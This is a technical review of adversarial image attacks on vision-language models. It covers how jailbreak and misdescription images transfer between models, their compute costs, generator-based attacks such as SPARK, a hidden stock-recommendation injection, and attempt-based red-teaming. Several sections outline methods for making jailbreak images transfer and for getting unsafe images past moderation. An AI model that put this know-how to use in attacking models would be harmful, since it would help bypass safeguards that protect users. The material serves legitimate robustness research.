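The team then optimized images against three different sets of eight VLMs. Each image jailbroke all eight models in its set but none of the models outside it. Within the set, it also worked on requests that the attack had not used. Jailbreaking eight models took about as many gradient steps as jailbreaking one. This suggests that having to work on all eight models did not seriously limit the choice of image, since the search should otherwise have taken longer.

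Schaeffer and colleagues suggest that images give an attacker too many options. Choosing 20 tokens from a vocabulary of 160,000 allows roughly 10¹⁰⁰ combinations, while the number of possible 512 × 512 images has about two million digits. Among that many images, there will be some that work against any eight models and have no effect on a ninth. If so, adding a few more surrogates would not help much. The team did not test this by restricting the space of allowed images, so it remains a conjecture, though later work supports it.

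Schaeffer's team also examined a 2024 claim by Niu and colleagues that images built on three VLMs jailbroke several others. Niu's team counted any reply that didn't start with a stock refusal as a success, so nonsense could count, and they gave no success rates for ordinary images. When Schaeffer's team sent one of the published example requests to the same LLaVA model with no image, the reply was almost as harmful as the published one. The success rate that Niu's team reported for LLaVA, about 25%, was also close to the rate at which the models in Schaeffer's study complied without any attack. A claim of transfer therefore needs a baseline from the same victim model and the same requests.

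### Transfer between near-copies

Schaeffer and colleagues did find some transfer between nearly identical models. They made a jailbreak image using a VLM that combines CLIP ViT-L and Vicuna 7B, then tested the image on close relatives of that VLM.

| Victim | Harmful-and-helpful score |
|---|---|
| The attacked model itself | about 87.5% |
| Same starting weights, extra training data | 40–60%, up from about 15% |
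| The attacked model after three passes over its training data instead of one | about 40%, against a baseline of about 30% |
| Same starting weights, connector trained alone first | no transfer |

The attack gradually stops working on a model as the model is trained further. The last row is more surprising, because the two models differ only in their training procedure. In one, the connector and the language model were trained together from the start, while in the other, the connector was trained alone before both were trained together. That difference was enough to stop the image from working, so the attack seems to depend on exactly how the connector translates encoder output for the language model.

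More surrogates did help when they were all near-copies of the victim. The team took nine such VLMs, held one out as the victim, and built the image on one, two or eight of the others. Transfer improved with each increase, and with eight surrogates the victim's score came close to the maximum. The exception was again the model with the separately trained connector, to which the image did not transfer even with eight surrogates.

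Few attackers have eight near-copies of a closed commercial model. They may be able to get them when a company fine-tunes an open VLM for a product, because the original weights and other people's fine-tuned versions are public. Model size isn't a factor here, since near-copies have the same number of parameters as the victim.

### Misdescription attacks built on more surrogates

When the aim is to make a model misdescribe an image, adding surrogates works well. Researchers who varied the number of surrogates, T, found that the success rate of a targeted attack rises in a straight line with the logarithm of T:

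ASR ≈ a + b · log T

Each doubling of the number of surrogates raises the attack's transfer success rate by the same number of percentage points until the rate nears its ceiling. If two surrogates gave 20% and four gave 35%, eight should give 50%. The first few surrogates therefore add the most, and an attacker with ten would need ten more to gain another 15 points.

They measured this first on image classifiers, including some with defences, and then on VLMs, with 12 public CLIP models as surrogates. The attack uses Zhao and colleagues' feature matching, averaged over all the surrogates, with a target image such as a cat or a ship. The result also depends on how the attack combines the surrogates' gradients, which often push the same colour value in opposite directions. Simply adding the gradients worked less well than methods designed to reduce this conflict.

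The researchers tested the images by asking each victim VLM to describe them and having a GPT model judge whether the description mentioned the target. The table shows success rates for seven of the nine victims, averaged over five targets (cat, car, ship, deer and bird).

| Victim | Success at 8/255, % | Success at 16/255, % |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-VL 7B | 44 | 84 |
| Llama 3.2 Vision 90B | 38 | 79 |
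| Pixtral Large | 39 | 78 |
| Qwen-VL Plus | 58 | 86 |
| GPT-4o | 47 | 86 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 32 | 78 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 38 | 73 |

The 90B Llama did five or six points better than the 7B DeepSeek, depending on the perturbation budget. They come from different companies and have different encoders, so this small gap can't be attributed to size. The choice of target mattered far more. At 16/255, GPT-4o mentioned the cat in 99% of cases and the car in 52%.

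In later tests, the same approach reached 90.0% on Qwen3-VL-235B and 85.0% on GPT-4o. Claude 3.5 Sonnet was exceptionally resistant in those tests, but only a few points better than the next most resistant model in the earlier ones.

The result for Qwen3-VL-235B is evidence against the view that size protects a model. The surrogates are image encoders much smaller than the victim, and the attacker needs neither the victim's weights nor any queries. If a large language model could detect tampering or recover the original content from damaged encoder output, that ability should have shown up here. Qwen3-VL's encoder hardly changes in size between versions, so nearly all of the growth to 235B went into parts of the model that process the encoder's output, which the attack has already corrupted. However, this is only one large model, and showing that size makes no difference would require testing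 the same images on the 4B, 8B and 32B versions and comparing the attack success rates.

The measure is also lenient, because a description counts if it mentions the target, even if it also mentions the photograph's original content. The researchers noticed that the perturbation increasingly resembled the target as they added surrogates. At 16/255, a victim model that reports a cat may partly be detecting a faint cat that is actually in the image, and a model with better vision could do this more often.

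### Why misdescription transfers and jailbreaks mostly don't

A misdescription attack moves the encoder's output towards the output for a real picture, such as one of a ship. Every VLM has learned from ordinary pictures to describe that kind of output as a ship. If the perturbation moves the victim encoder's output in roughly the same direction as the surrogates', the rest of the victim model will describe a ship without further help from the attacker.

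A jailbreak has no such real picture to imitate, because no ordinary photograph makes a model comply with harmful requests. The attacker has to find an image whose encoder output happens to have this effect on one particular connector and language model, and nothing in training would make other models react the same way. This would explain why a shared encoder didn't help in Schaeffer and colleagues' tests. Training adjusted only the connector and the language model of their VLMs, so two models with the same encoder received identical vectors for the attacked image, but one complied and the other didn't.

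The attacks differ in other ways that push in the same direction:

- The misdescription attack changes each value by at most 8 or 16 levels, while the jailbreak images had no limit, which leaves more room to overfit.
- It makes a new image for each case, while one jailbreak image has to work for every request.
- It uses only the surrogates' encoders, while the jailbreak attack uses gradients through whole VLMs, including the parts in which models differ most.

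The number of surrogates can't be the reason, since eight and twelve are close. Neither team ran both kinds of attack on the same models, so it isn't clear how much each difference contributes.

### Jailbreak images that transfer from one surrogate

Schaeffer and colleagues reported only that they had failed to find transferable jailbreaks, and said that a different way of optimizing the image might succeed. Cui, Li and colleagues (2026) built an attack of that sort, called UltraBreak, in *Toward Universal and Transferable Jailbreak Attacks on Vision-Language Models*. It uses a single surrogate, Qwen2-VL-7B, and produces one image for all requests. They require the image to keep working when rotated, resized or moved, and they penalize fine pixel noise. They also reward any answer with the right meaning, whereas earlier attacks required an exact string of words.

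On five other open VLMs, the average attack success rate was 71.1% on SafeBench and 52.2% on AdvBench, two sets of harmful requests. Without an attack, the same models complied with 40.6% and 6.0% of the requests, respectively. AdvBench is the more informative test because the baseline on SafeBench is so high.

Some of the gain comes from text. The attack wraps each request in a fixed instruction, and the team measured how well that instruction works without the image. The table gives AdvBench success rates, in percent, for the four victim models in that comparison.

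| Victim | No attack | Added text only | Added text and image |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-VL-Chat | 1.9 | 10.4 | 71.9 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 0.0 | 0.4 | 35.8 |
| LLaVA-1.6 (Mistral 7B) | 21.4 | 91.2 | 92.9 |
| GLM-4.1V-9B | 2.1 | 2.1 | 30.0 |

On LLaVA, the text accounted for nearly all of the attack's success. On the other three models, the image raised success by 28 to 62 points, far more than any transfer Schaeffer's team saw between unrelated models. A second evaluator, which scores how specific and convincing a harmful answer is from 0 to 1, gave lower scores for the two harder victims, averaging 0.27 for Qwen2.5-VL and 0.19 for GLM. Both models had scored 0.02 without an attack, so the transfer is real but partial.

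Cui and colleagues also reran two earlier jailbreak methods, which performed as expected from Schaeffer's results. One succeeded on 97.8% of SafeBench requests against the surrogate but averaged 20.0% on the other models, half the rate without an attack. An image that jailbreaks one model can apparently make another less likely to give a harmful answer, perhaps because it disrupts the reply.

The results on commercial models are weaker. Success rose from 26% to 39% on GPT-4.1 nano, from 28% to 42% on Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite and from 6% to 16% on Claude 3 Haiku. The rates imply about 50 requests per model, so each gain is five to seven requests. Pooled over the three models, the gain is a little more than twice its standard error. The team left the most harmful requests out of this test and did not report how the added text performed without the image. All three models are also small and cheap,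 so we can infer little about larger ones.

### Narrow minima and overfitting

Cui and colleagues attribute the failures of earlier attacks to a spiky loss landscape, in which the loss changes abruptly when the image changes slightly. Suppose the surrogate complies only when one colour value is between 4.5 and 5.5 levels above the original, and the victim's range is the same width but two levels higher. An image tuned to 5 works on the surrogate and fails on the victim. If both ranges were ten levels wide, the same shift would hardly matter.

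To check this, the team computed the loss on a 30 × 30 grid of images around a partly optimized one, along two random directions. The loss that requires exact words had sharp jumps and scattered low points, while the new loss had broad low regions. Two directions cover very little of a space with more than a hundred thousand dimensions, and a smooth loss alone produced little transfer. When the team kept the new loss but removed the restrictions on the image, the attack's success rate on AdvBench was 63% on the surrogate, 2% on Qwen2.5-VL and 9% on GLM.

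Averaged over the four victims in the table above, that version reached 29.9%, versus 25.5% for the added text alone. Keeping the restrictions but using the old loss gave 40.2%, and the full method gave 57.6%. Restricting the image therefore mattered more than smoothing the loss, though the attack needed both to do well. This fits Schaeffer's conjecture about too much freedom. It also suggests that an attacker who wants a transferable jailbreak gains more from restricting the image than from adding surrogates.

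Cui's team found that attacks generally transferred better from a larger surrogate and worse to a larger victim. They built the adversarial image on the 2B or 7B version of Qwen2-VL and tested it on Qwen2.5-VL at 3B, 7B and 32B. This comparison is fairer than most because the victims belong to one family, but it covers only three sizes. Larger models may also refuse more harmful requests for reasons unrelated to images, such as the safety training that Howe and colleagues credited for a similar trend under text attacks. Cui's team expects attacks built on larger surrogates to transfer to larger victims but has not tested this yet.

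### A jailbreak through the encoder

Attacks can also get around the problem by targeting the encoder's output, as the misdescription attacks do. *Multi-Faceted Attack* (Yang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) adjusts an image until its vectors, after the connector, resemble those of a written instruction to ignore safety rules. It combines the image with a text prompt and a string that misleads content filters. Together, they succeeded on 58.5% of attempts across 17 VLMs and a little over 52% across the nine commercial ones, as judged by a majority of five human raters.

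Those headline figures show little about the image's effect, because the text prompt is a strong attack by itself. The team also tested the image and text separately on six open models, using an image built on MiniGPT-4's encoder. The table gives success rates in percent.

| Victim | No attack | Image alone | All three parts |
|---|---|---|---|
| MiniGPT-4 (supplied the encoder) | 32.5 | 90.0 | 100 |
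| LLaVA-1.5-13B | 17.5 | 50.0 | 77.5 |
| mPLUG-Owl2 | 25.0 | 85.0 | 85.0 |
| Qwen-VL-Chat | 15.0 | 67.5 | 35.0 |
| Llama-3.2-11B-Vision | 10.0 | 17.5 | 57.5 |
| NVLM-D-72B | 5.0 | 47.5 | 82.5 |

Yang and colleagues report an average of 59.6% for the image alone, but this includes MiniGPT-4, whose encoder the attacker had. Without it, the average is 53.5%, up from 14.5% with no attack. The rates differ by multiples of 2.5 points, which implies 40 requests per model and a margin of error of about 15 points on a rate near 50%. Most of the gains are still too large to be chance.

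The results for the 72B model don't suggest that larger models are more robust. It complied least often before the attack, but the image raised its compliance rate by 42.5 points, more than for the 13B LLaVA and far more than for the 11B Llama 3.2. The image clearly failed only on Llama 3.2, where compliance rose by 7.5 points. That model's connector doesn't place image information among the words of the prompt, so an image made to imitate a written instruction may have no effect on it.

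Yang's team attributes this transfer to what it calls a monoculture, in which many VLMs rely on similar visual representations and so share weaknesses. That is hard to reconcile with Schaeffer's finding that images failed to transfer even between models with the same encoder. The results may differ because Yang's team matches a fixed set of vectors, which is closer to the misdescription attacks than to a search for particular output words. Testing Yang's image on Schaeffer's models would show whether the method or the choice of target models made the difference.

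### Three surrogates against recent commercial models

*One Attack to Fool Them All* (Nie, Zhang and colleagues, September 2026) shows that a misdescription attack can often succeed with few surrogates. Its method, O-Attack, uses three CLIP models, two of them of the smaller ViT-B type. On ten commercial models, O-Attack had an average success rate of 77.1%, compared with 44.0% for FOA-Attack and 36.2% for M-Attack, two earlier attacks that used the same three surrogates. The table shows three of the ten commercial models.

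| Victim | M-Attack, % | O-Attack, % |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 29.1 | 77.2 |
| Claude 4.6 | 42.8 | 81.6 |
| Gemini 3.1 | 38.2 | 80.9 |

With the number of surrogates held at three, a better method more than doubled the success rate. The logarithmic law is therefore best applied to one attack method at a time. It predicts how much an attacker gains by adding surrogates to a given method, but not how many surrogates a better method would need.

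Earlier attacks compare images by the output of the surrogate encoder's last layer. Nie and colleagues measured, layer by layer, how similarly surrogate and victim networks arrange the same 1,000 captioned pictures. They found that some pairs of earlier layers, for instance in CLIP ViT-G and InternVL3.5, were more alike than the last layers. They conclude that the last layer favours solutions specific to the surrogate, so O-Attack matches the target across several late layers and penalizes images that suit one surrogate much better than another. The measurement covered only two surrogates and two victims, but it is one of the few direct comparisons of surrogate and victim encoders. Most transfer studies infer their similarity from the attack's success.

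Without parameter counts for these commercial models, the results can't show a trend with size, but they do show that newer, more capable models were still vulnerable to the attack. Asking the models to reason for longer was not a reliable defence either, since a model can reason carefully from a false description of the picture and still be wrong. Longer reasoning sometimes made the attack more effective.

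The same attack also got unsafe images past content moderation. This doesn't require a jailbreak image, because a moderation system that misdescribes a picture will approve it while still following its rules.

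## The computing cost of single-pass and iterative image attacks

The transfer attacks that succeed on recent commercial models take hundreds of gradient steps per image. A trained generator replaces those steps with a few runs of one network, which makes it attractive for comparing many models of many sizes. How much testers can rely on it depends on its total computation, including training, and on how often it fails where a slower attack succeeds.

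### Counting the cost of an iterative attack

At each step of a transfer attack, every surrogate runs once forwards on the current image, to measure how close it is to the target, and once backwards, to compute the gradient. For T steps, the cost per image is

C_iter = T · Σₘ (Fₘ + Bₘ)

where Fₘ and Bₘ are the costs of one forward and one backward pass through surrogate m. If the surrogates are equally large, this is the number of steps times the number of surrogates times one forward-and-backward pass.

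*Beyond Random Starts* (Shahgir, Khan and colleagues, 2026) measures computation in TFLOPs, or trillions of arithmetic operations. A forward pass through its three surrogates (two CLIP encoders and DINOv2, all of the medium ViT-B size) takes about 0.090 TFLOPs, and a backward pass takes about the same, so 300 steps should take about 54 TFLOPs. The paper counts 56.1 TFLOPs for MPCAttack and 57.0 for PRAFAttack, two published attacks that run 300 steps.

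MPCAttack and PRAFAttack both push an image's features towards those of a target picture. Li, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Paradigm Collaborative Adversarial Attack Against Multi-Modal Large Language Models*, built MPCAttack around three kinds of surrogate model: CLIP, DINOv2 and the encoder of a small VLM. PRAFAttack, which Wang, Ma and colleagues (2026) introduced in *Adversarial Attacks Against MLLMs via Progressive Resolution Processing and Adaptive Feature Alignment*, also matches features from the surrogates' middle layers and starts from a coarse version of the target picture.

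The compute formula doesn't include the victim model, so building a transferred image takes the same compute whether the victim has 7 billion or 72 billion parameters. A white-box attack takes more compute on a larger victim unless the attacker targets only the encoder.

The number of surrogate encoders does not reliably indicate how much computation an attack needs, because encoders differ greatly in size. PRAFAttack's strongest version uses five encoders instead of three, one of them a much larger CLIP-type network, and its computation rises from 57.0 to 893.3 TFLOPs per image, almost sixteenfold.

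Step counts can also mislead, because some attacks do more computation per step. Zhao, Li and colleagues (2026) report in *Pushing the Frontier of Black-Box LVLM Attacks via Fine-Grained Detail Targeting* that their M-Attack-V2 does better with 100 steps than the original M-Attack does with 500. But M-Attack-V2 averages the gradients of ten crops of the image at every step, so its 100 steps need about 1,000 forward-and-backward passes per surrogate, twice as many as M-Attack's 500. Shahgir's team reports that M-Attack-V2 uses 1,366 TFLOPs for 300 steps, 24 times as many as PRAFAttack, and that it succeeded less often than PRAFAttack in their tests.

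### AnyAttack

*AnyAttack* (Zhang, Ye and colleagues, 2024; presented at the computer-vision conference CVPR 2025) introduced a trained generator that needs no gradients at attack time. A frozen CLIP encoder turns the target picture into a vector, and a second network turns that vector into a noise pattern within a budget of 16/255. Training rewards the second network when adding the pattern to an unrelated photograph makes CLIP's output nearly the same as for the target picture. Because the target picture serves as its own label, the team could train on LAION-400M, a collection of about 400 million web images, without using the captions.

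Because the pattern depends only on the target, an attacker with one target can run the generator once and add the result to any number of photographs.

Training the generator took a lot of compute. The team ran 520,000 steps with 1,800 images each, or 936 million images in total, and then fine-tuned the generator with two more surrogates. Shahgir's team puts one run of the finished generator at 0.013 TFLOPs. One such run for each training image would total about 12 million TFLOPs, and training also needs backward passes and extra runs of CLIP.

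AnyAttack's success rate varies widely between studies. In the original test, which used 100 target pictures, GPT-4o mini rated the target's description as at least partly relevant to the altered image 38% of the time, and Gemini 1.5 Flash 31% of the time. Later teams had the attacked model caption the altered image, then had a language model judge whether the caption matched the target. By that measure, Li and colleagues found success rates of 0.4% to 1.3% on eight models, while the M-Attack-V2 team, using a similar measure, found 28% on GPT-6 Astra and 31% on Claude Sonnet 5.5. The teams may have run different versions of the generator, but none of them explains the gap.

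Other attacks show similar discrepancies. MPCAttack fooled Qwen2.5-VL-7B 32.5% of the time in its developers' test and 76.5% in the test by Wang and colleagues. Success rates are therefore comparable only within a single study.

AnyAttack attacked three CLIP encoders and measured how well each matched the altered images to the target's captions. When the generator had trained with only the small CLIP ViT-B/32 as its surrogate, the average match rate was 26.2% for a ViT-B/16, 17.3% for the larger ViT-L/14 and 15.2% for a higher-resolution ViT-L/14. After fine-tuning with two extra surrogates, one of them a ViT-L/14 from another family, the rates were 35.9%, 33.7% and 33.2%. The larger encoders' apparent advantage shrank from about 10 points to between 2 and 3. They had probably looked safer because they were less like the original surrogate.

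### SPARK

Shahgir's team built a generator called SPARK that sees both the photograph and the target. It starts from random noise and improves it by running the same small network several times. If x is the photograph, z the surrogates' output for the target, and G the network, run k computes

hₖ₊₁ = hₖ + G(x, z, tanh(hₖ), k),  δₖ₊₁ = ε · tanh(hₖ₊₁)

The output of tanh lies between −1 and 1, so the perturbation δ always stays within the budget ε. SPARK counts as a single-pass attack here, although it runs its network four or six times, because it never checks during the attack whether the current image works. Four runs take 0.373 TFLOPs, about as much as two gradient steps on the three surrogates.

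The team trained SPARK with PRAFAttack's objective on 50,400 image pairs from 800 ImageNet classes, giving each source class one fixed target class. They tested it against six open VLMs on 1,000 new pairs from the same 800 classes, 1,000 pairs from 200 unseen classes, and 1,000 pairs from ObjectNet, a separate photo collection. An attack succeeded if a language model rated the similarity between the victim's captions of the altered image and the target image at 0.5 or higher on a scale from 0 to 1. The table gives average success rates in percent at a budget of 16/255.

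| Attack | TFLOPs per image | Seen classes | Unseen classes | ObjectNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| M-Attack-V2, 300 steps | 1,366 | 50.5 | 49.7 | 30.7 |
| MPCAttack, 300 steps | 56.1 | 48.5 | 44.7 | 31.6 |
| PRAFAttack, 300 steps | 57.0 | 61.6 | 58.8 | 43.0 |
| AnyAttack | 0.013 | 0.4 | 0.3 | 1.2 |
| SPARK, 1 run | 0.161 | 42.2 | 31.6 | 14.2 |
| SPARK, 4 runs | 0.373 | 53.4 | 40.8 | 19.9 |
| SPARK, 6 runs | 0.515 | 54.9 | 42.8 | 20.7 |

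On seen classes, six runs of SPARK beat MPCAttack by 6.4 points with about a hundredth of the compute, and four runs beat it by 4.9 points with about a 150th. This test is easier than it looks, because SPARK had trained on the same pairings of source and target class, though with different photographs. SPARK falls slightly behind MPCAttack on unseen classes and well behind it on ObjectNet, where SPARK succeeds about half as often as PRAFAttack.

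SPARK is more dependable as a starting point for iterative attacks, which normally begin with random noise. Starting from SPARK's output, PRAFAttack reached 63.4% on seen classes in 50 steps, slightly more than the 61.6% it reached in 300 steps from noise. The shorter attack takes about 10 TFLOPs instead of 57. At 300 steps, starting from SPARK's output instead of noise added 7.4 points on seen classes, 7.8 on unseen classes and 9.0 on ObjectNet. It also improved MPCAttack and M-Attack-V2 by 9 to 15 points across the three test sets, although SPARK had not trained on their objectives. The gradient steps seem to correct SPARK's errors on unfamiliar images.

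### When a generator becomes cheaper

A generator's cost for N images is one training bill plus a small amount per image, C_train + N · C_gen, while the iterative attack costs N · C_iter. The two are equal when

N = C_train / (C_iter − C_gen)

The hundredfold saving leaves out C_train. For each training sample, the team ran SPARK's network four times forwards and backwards, and the three surrogates as well. That comes to about 1.57 TFLOPs, and training used 8.2 million samples. The measured total was 13.1 million TFLOPs, so against PRAFAttack with three surrogates,

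N = 13,100,000 / (57.0 − 0.4) ≈ 231,000 images

Below that number, PRAFAttack uses less compute, and it also succeeds more often on these tests. Spread over the 3,000 test pairs, SPARK's training compute comes to about 4,400 TFLOPs per pair, 77 times what PRAFAttack uses per image. With training included, an attacker would need about 70 million images for the four-run version to use a hundredth of MPCAttack's compute. The six-run version, which set the 54.9% record, would have needed about 50% more training compute if it used the same number of samples.

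Shahgir's team gives a much lower break-even point of about 22,000 images, but for a different use. They compare running the compute-heavy five-encoder PRAFAttack for 300 steps from noise with running it for 100 steps from SPARK's output, which works about as well. The shorter run saves roughly 595 TFLOPs per image, so it takes fewer images to offset the training compute.

The team has published SPARK's weights, so many attackers can skip training and need compute only to run the generator. But a generator works well only at the perturbation budget it was trained for. When the team shrank or clipped SPARK's perturbations from 16/255 to 8/255, success on seen classes fell to 5.3% at best. A second training run, at 8/255, produced a generator that reached 22.1%, close to PRAFAttack's 22.5%.

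### Whether larger victims resist better

PRAFAttack's success rates show no trend with model size across the six open victim models in the SPARK study. The table gives these rates, in percent, on seen classes after 300 steps.

| Victim | Started from noise | Started from SPARK |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL 8B | 67.9 | 76.6 |
| Gemma 4 12B | 67.1 | 71.9 |
| InternVL3.5 8B | 65.4 | 72.5 |
| GLM-4.6V Flash | 64.1 | 71.3 |
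| Kimi-VL A3B | 61.3 | 68.2 |
| Phi-4-reasoning-vision 15B | 43.8 | 53.3 |

Phi-4 at 15B is the hardest to fool, but Gemma 4 at 12B is among the easiest, and the two 8B models are close to Gemma. The models come from six developers, so size is only one of many differences between them. Gemma has no separate image encoder, yet images built to fool standalone encoders fooled it 67% of the time. Attacks can therefore transfer to a model that doesn't contain the same kind of encoder, presumably because Gemma's early layers learned features similar to those of the encoders from similar pictures.

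The team tested three frontier models only with SPARK as a starting point for the five-encoder PRAFAttack. On seen classes, the success rate rose from 31.9% to 36.8% on GPT-6.1 Sol, from 69.1% to 72.1% on Claude Opus 5.5, and from 45.5% to 50.7% on Gemini 4 Argon. Without parameter counts, these results cannot show how model size affects robustness. Replacing the judge, Qwen3.8-27B, with GPT-6.1 Terra had a larger effect than these gains, raising the average success rate of the five-encoder attack on the open models from 72.6% to 82.4% for the same captions.

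Wang's team ran a better test of the effect of model size. They ran eight attacks on 1,000 image pairs and measured how long each attack took to build an image. The victim models include the 7B and 72B versions of Qwen2.5-VL and two InternVL models of 14B and 78B. The table gives success rates in percent, with the smaller model first.

| Attack | Seconds per image | Qwen2.5-VL 7B / 72B | InternVL 14B / 78B |
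|---|---|---|---|
| Chain of Attack | 68 | 0.1 / 0.1 | 0.1 / 0.1 |
| AnyAttack | far below 1 | 2.2 / 1.3 | 1.8 / 0.3 |
| AdvDiffVLM | 113 | 21.8 / 20.3 | 26.1 / 20.7 |
| M-Attack | 105 | 53.8 / 51.9 | 63.1 / 43.1 |
| FOA-Attack | 245 | 56.8 / 56.6 | 65.9 / 48.2 |
| M-Attack-V2 | 140 | 72.3 / 70.9 | 77.6 / 65.3 |
| MPCAttack | 85 | 76.5 / 74.0 | 83.9 / 78.0 |
| PRAFAttack | 109 | 86.0 / 85.9 | 89.5 / 86.1 |

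The 72B Qwen resisted these transferred images almost no better than the 7B, despite having ten times as many parameters. It did better under six of the eight attacks, by at most 2.5 points, and the two models were practically level under the other two, Chain of Attack and PRAFAttack. With a stricter similarity threshold of 0.8, PRAFAttack fooled the 72B model slightly more often than the 7B (38.3% against 36.9%).

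The InternVL columns show that a weak attack can make a larger model look more robust. M-Attack succeeded 20 points less often on the 78B model than on the 14B. The gap was 12 points under M-Attack-V2, 6 under MPCAttack and 3 under PRAFAttack. PRAFAttack's gap was also small at the stricter threshold, where its success rates were 44.6% and 42.9%, so the narrowing isn't only a result of rates approaching 100%. The two models belong to different generations of InternVL and differ in more than size, so M-Attack's 20-point gap may have come from a poorer match between the 78B model and the surrogates.

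An attack's running time is only loosely related to its success. FOA-Attack is the slowest of the eight attacks and ranks fourth in success. M-Attack-V2 uses ten crops but takes only a third more time than M-Attack, which uses one, probably because a graphics processor handles several crops at once. Ranking the attacks by running time therefore gives a different order from ranking them by number of operations.

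### Where more steps stop paying

Shahgir's team places the start of diminishing returns for these transfer attacks at around 300 steps. From a random start, doubling PRAFAttack's steps from 300 to 600 raised its success rate on seen classes from 61.6% to 66.8%. From a SPARK start, the curve flattens much earlier:

- the first 50 steps added 10.0 points, from 53.4% to 63.4%;
- the next 250 added 5.6 points, to 69.0%;
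- the 300 after that added 1.2 points, to 70.2%.

More steps still help PRAFAttack after 1,000 iterations, so "flat" here means a small gain for the added compute. Doubling the steps adds about five points and takes 57 more TFLOPs. Moving to five encoders adds 11 points but takes another 836 TFLOPs per image.

Gains stop partly because the attack optimizes for the surrogates rather than the victim itself. In a side experiment with SPARK, giving each of the four runs its own network quadrupled the parameters from 9.8 to 39.1 million. The larger generator fitted the surrogates better on both training and validation images, but its success rate on the victims fell from 53.4% to 50.8%.

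White-box attacks can also overfit to the prompts they are trained on. Schlarmann and Hein (2026), in *Visual Memory Injection Attacks for Multi-Turn Conversations*, altered images within 8/255 so that Qwen3-VL 8B would behave normally until the user asked which stock to buy, and then recommend a particular one. Increasing the number of APGD steps from 500 to 2,000 raised the success rate at nearly every conversation length. Increasing it to 8,000 quadrupled the compute but brought no consistent gain, and the attack worked less well in a conversation about holiday plans that it had not trained on. Each success rate comes from only 20 images, so a small drop could be chance.

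No fixed number of steps is enough for every test. PRAFAttack approached its limit after several hundred steps, while Schlarmann and Hein's harder objective needed about 2,000. A good starting point can reduce the number needed by a factor of six.

### What a cheap test can certify

A model's true vulnerability at a given budget is the share of images for which some perturbation within the budget works. Any one attack finds only some of those perturbations, so

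true vulnerability ≥ highest success rate of any attack tried

A successful attack therefore shows that harmful perturbations exist, even if it uses little compute. SPARK's 53.4% success rate on seen classes means that at least about half of those images have such perturbations. The judge could inflate this rate by accepting captions that match the target by accident, but AnyAttack scored only 0.4% in the same test with the same judge, so accidental matches must be rare.

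When an attack that uses little compute fails, that is very weak evidence that a model is robust. Against the 72B Qwen, AnyAttack reached its target on 1.3% of image pairs and PRAFAttack on 85.9% of the same pairs, with the same budget and judge. A tester who ran only AnyAttack would have concluded that the model was nearly immune. Similarly, in white-box tests on LLaVA, one FGSM step left most of the captioning score intact, while APGD destroyed it.

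Tests that use little compute are just as unreliable for comparing models of different sizes. AnyAttack succeeded on 18 of 1,000 images with the 14B InternVL and on 3 with the 78B, a sixfold difference, but PRAFAttack succeeded on 895 and 861. An attack's success rate is only a lower bound on a model's vulnerability, so the model with the lower rate may be the more vulnerable one. This applies to every claim that a larger VLM is safer because it was rarely fooled by a single gradient step, a generator or an image built on one small surrogate.

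Cheap attacks are still useful for saving compute. A tester can run SPARK first, check the results on the victim, and use gradient steps only on the images that survive. At SPARK's 53.4% success rate, PRAFAttack would have to process the remaining 46.6%, and the average cost would be

0.4 + 0.466 × 57.0 ≈ 27 TFLOPs per image

which is less than half the cost of running PRAFAttack on everything. The combined success rate can't be lower than PRAFAttack's own, because every image that PRAFAttack would have fooled the victim with either falls to SPARK first or still goes through PRAFAttack. The result remains a lower bound, and a better attack could still raise it.

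## Single attempts and repeated attempts in red-teaming studies

In red-teaming, testers attack a system the way a hostile user would. In most red-teaming studies of language models and VLMs, they give the model a list of harmful requests it should refuse and count how many it answers. To get past refusals, they reword the request, compose a picture to go with it, or both, usually without adding fine pixel noise. These studies therefore test a model's safety training more than its vision encoder, and many of them use no images.

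Most red-teamers see only the model's replies, so they measure effort in queries (messages sent to the victim model), turns (exchanges within one conversation) or tokens (the word pieces in the input and output of all the models involved) rather than gradient steps. A test that sends one prompt per request uses few queries, but a model that refuses the first prompt may comply with the fifth.

The gain from later attempts depends on how a model's failures are spread across requests. If each attempt at a request independently succeeds with probability p, the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds is 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ. The table applies this formula to three hypothetical models and gives success rates in percent.

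| Imaginary model | 1 attempt | 5 attempts | 20 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: every attempt has a 5% chance | 5 | 23 | 64 |
| B: every attempt has a 10% chance | 10 | 41 | 88 |
| C: 10% of requests always succeed, the rest never | 10 | 10 | 10 |

After one attempt, B and C look equally safe and A looks safer than both, but after five attempts C is the safest by a wide margin. Real attempts aren't independent, since an attacker can learn from each refusal, but a tester still can't determine from the success rate after one attempt which of these models the real one resembles.

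### Model size when each request gets one prompt

The most useful multimodal comparison of model sizes comes from *Jailbreaking Multimodal Large Language Models using Multi-Clip Video* by Kang, Sun and colleagues (2026). For each of 1,460 harmful requests, they generated illustrative videos of one to four short clips and sent each video once. In one version, the request came as text alongside the video, and in the other it appeared as writing inside the video. GPT-4o mini scored every reply for harmfulness from 1 to 5, and only a 5 counted as a success. The table gives success rates in percent, averaged over the four video lengths.

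| Family and sizes | Request sent as text | Request written in the video |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL 7B / 32B / 72B | 61.9 / 78.2 / 51.2 | 77.2 / 81.0 / 75.4 |
| Qwen3-VL 8B / 32B | 56.1 / 62.2 | 72.6 / 65.4 |
| InternVL3.5 8B / 38B | 51.5 / 60.7 | 64.8 / 65.7 |

When the request was sent as text, the 32B Qwen2.5-VL was easier to attack than the 7B version, and the 72B was harder to attack than either. Whether size seems to make a VLM more or less safe therefore depends on which of these models are compared. The sample is large enough that chance can't explain these gaps. In the two newer families, Qwen3-VL and InternVL, the larger model was easier to attack with text requests. When the request was written in the video, the larger Qwen3-VL was harder to attack than the smaller one, and the two InternVL models were about equal.

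The 72B model's advantage over the 7B shrank from 10.7 points to 1.8 when the request moved from the text into the video. This may be because safety training consists mostly of written requests, so any extra caution the larger model learned applies mainly to text. Prompt design mattered about as much as model size. Going from one clip to four raised attack success on text requests by 18 points for the 7B model and by 14 for the 72B.

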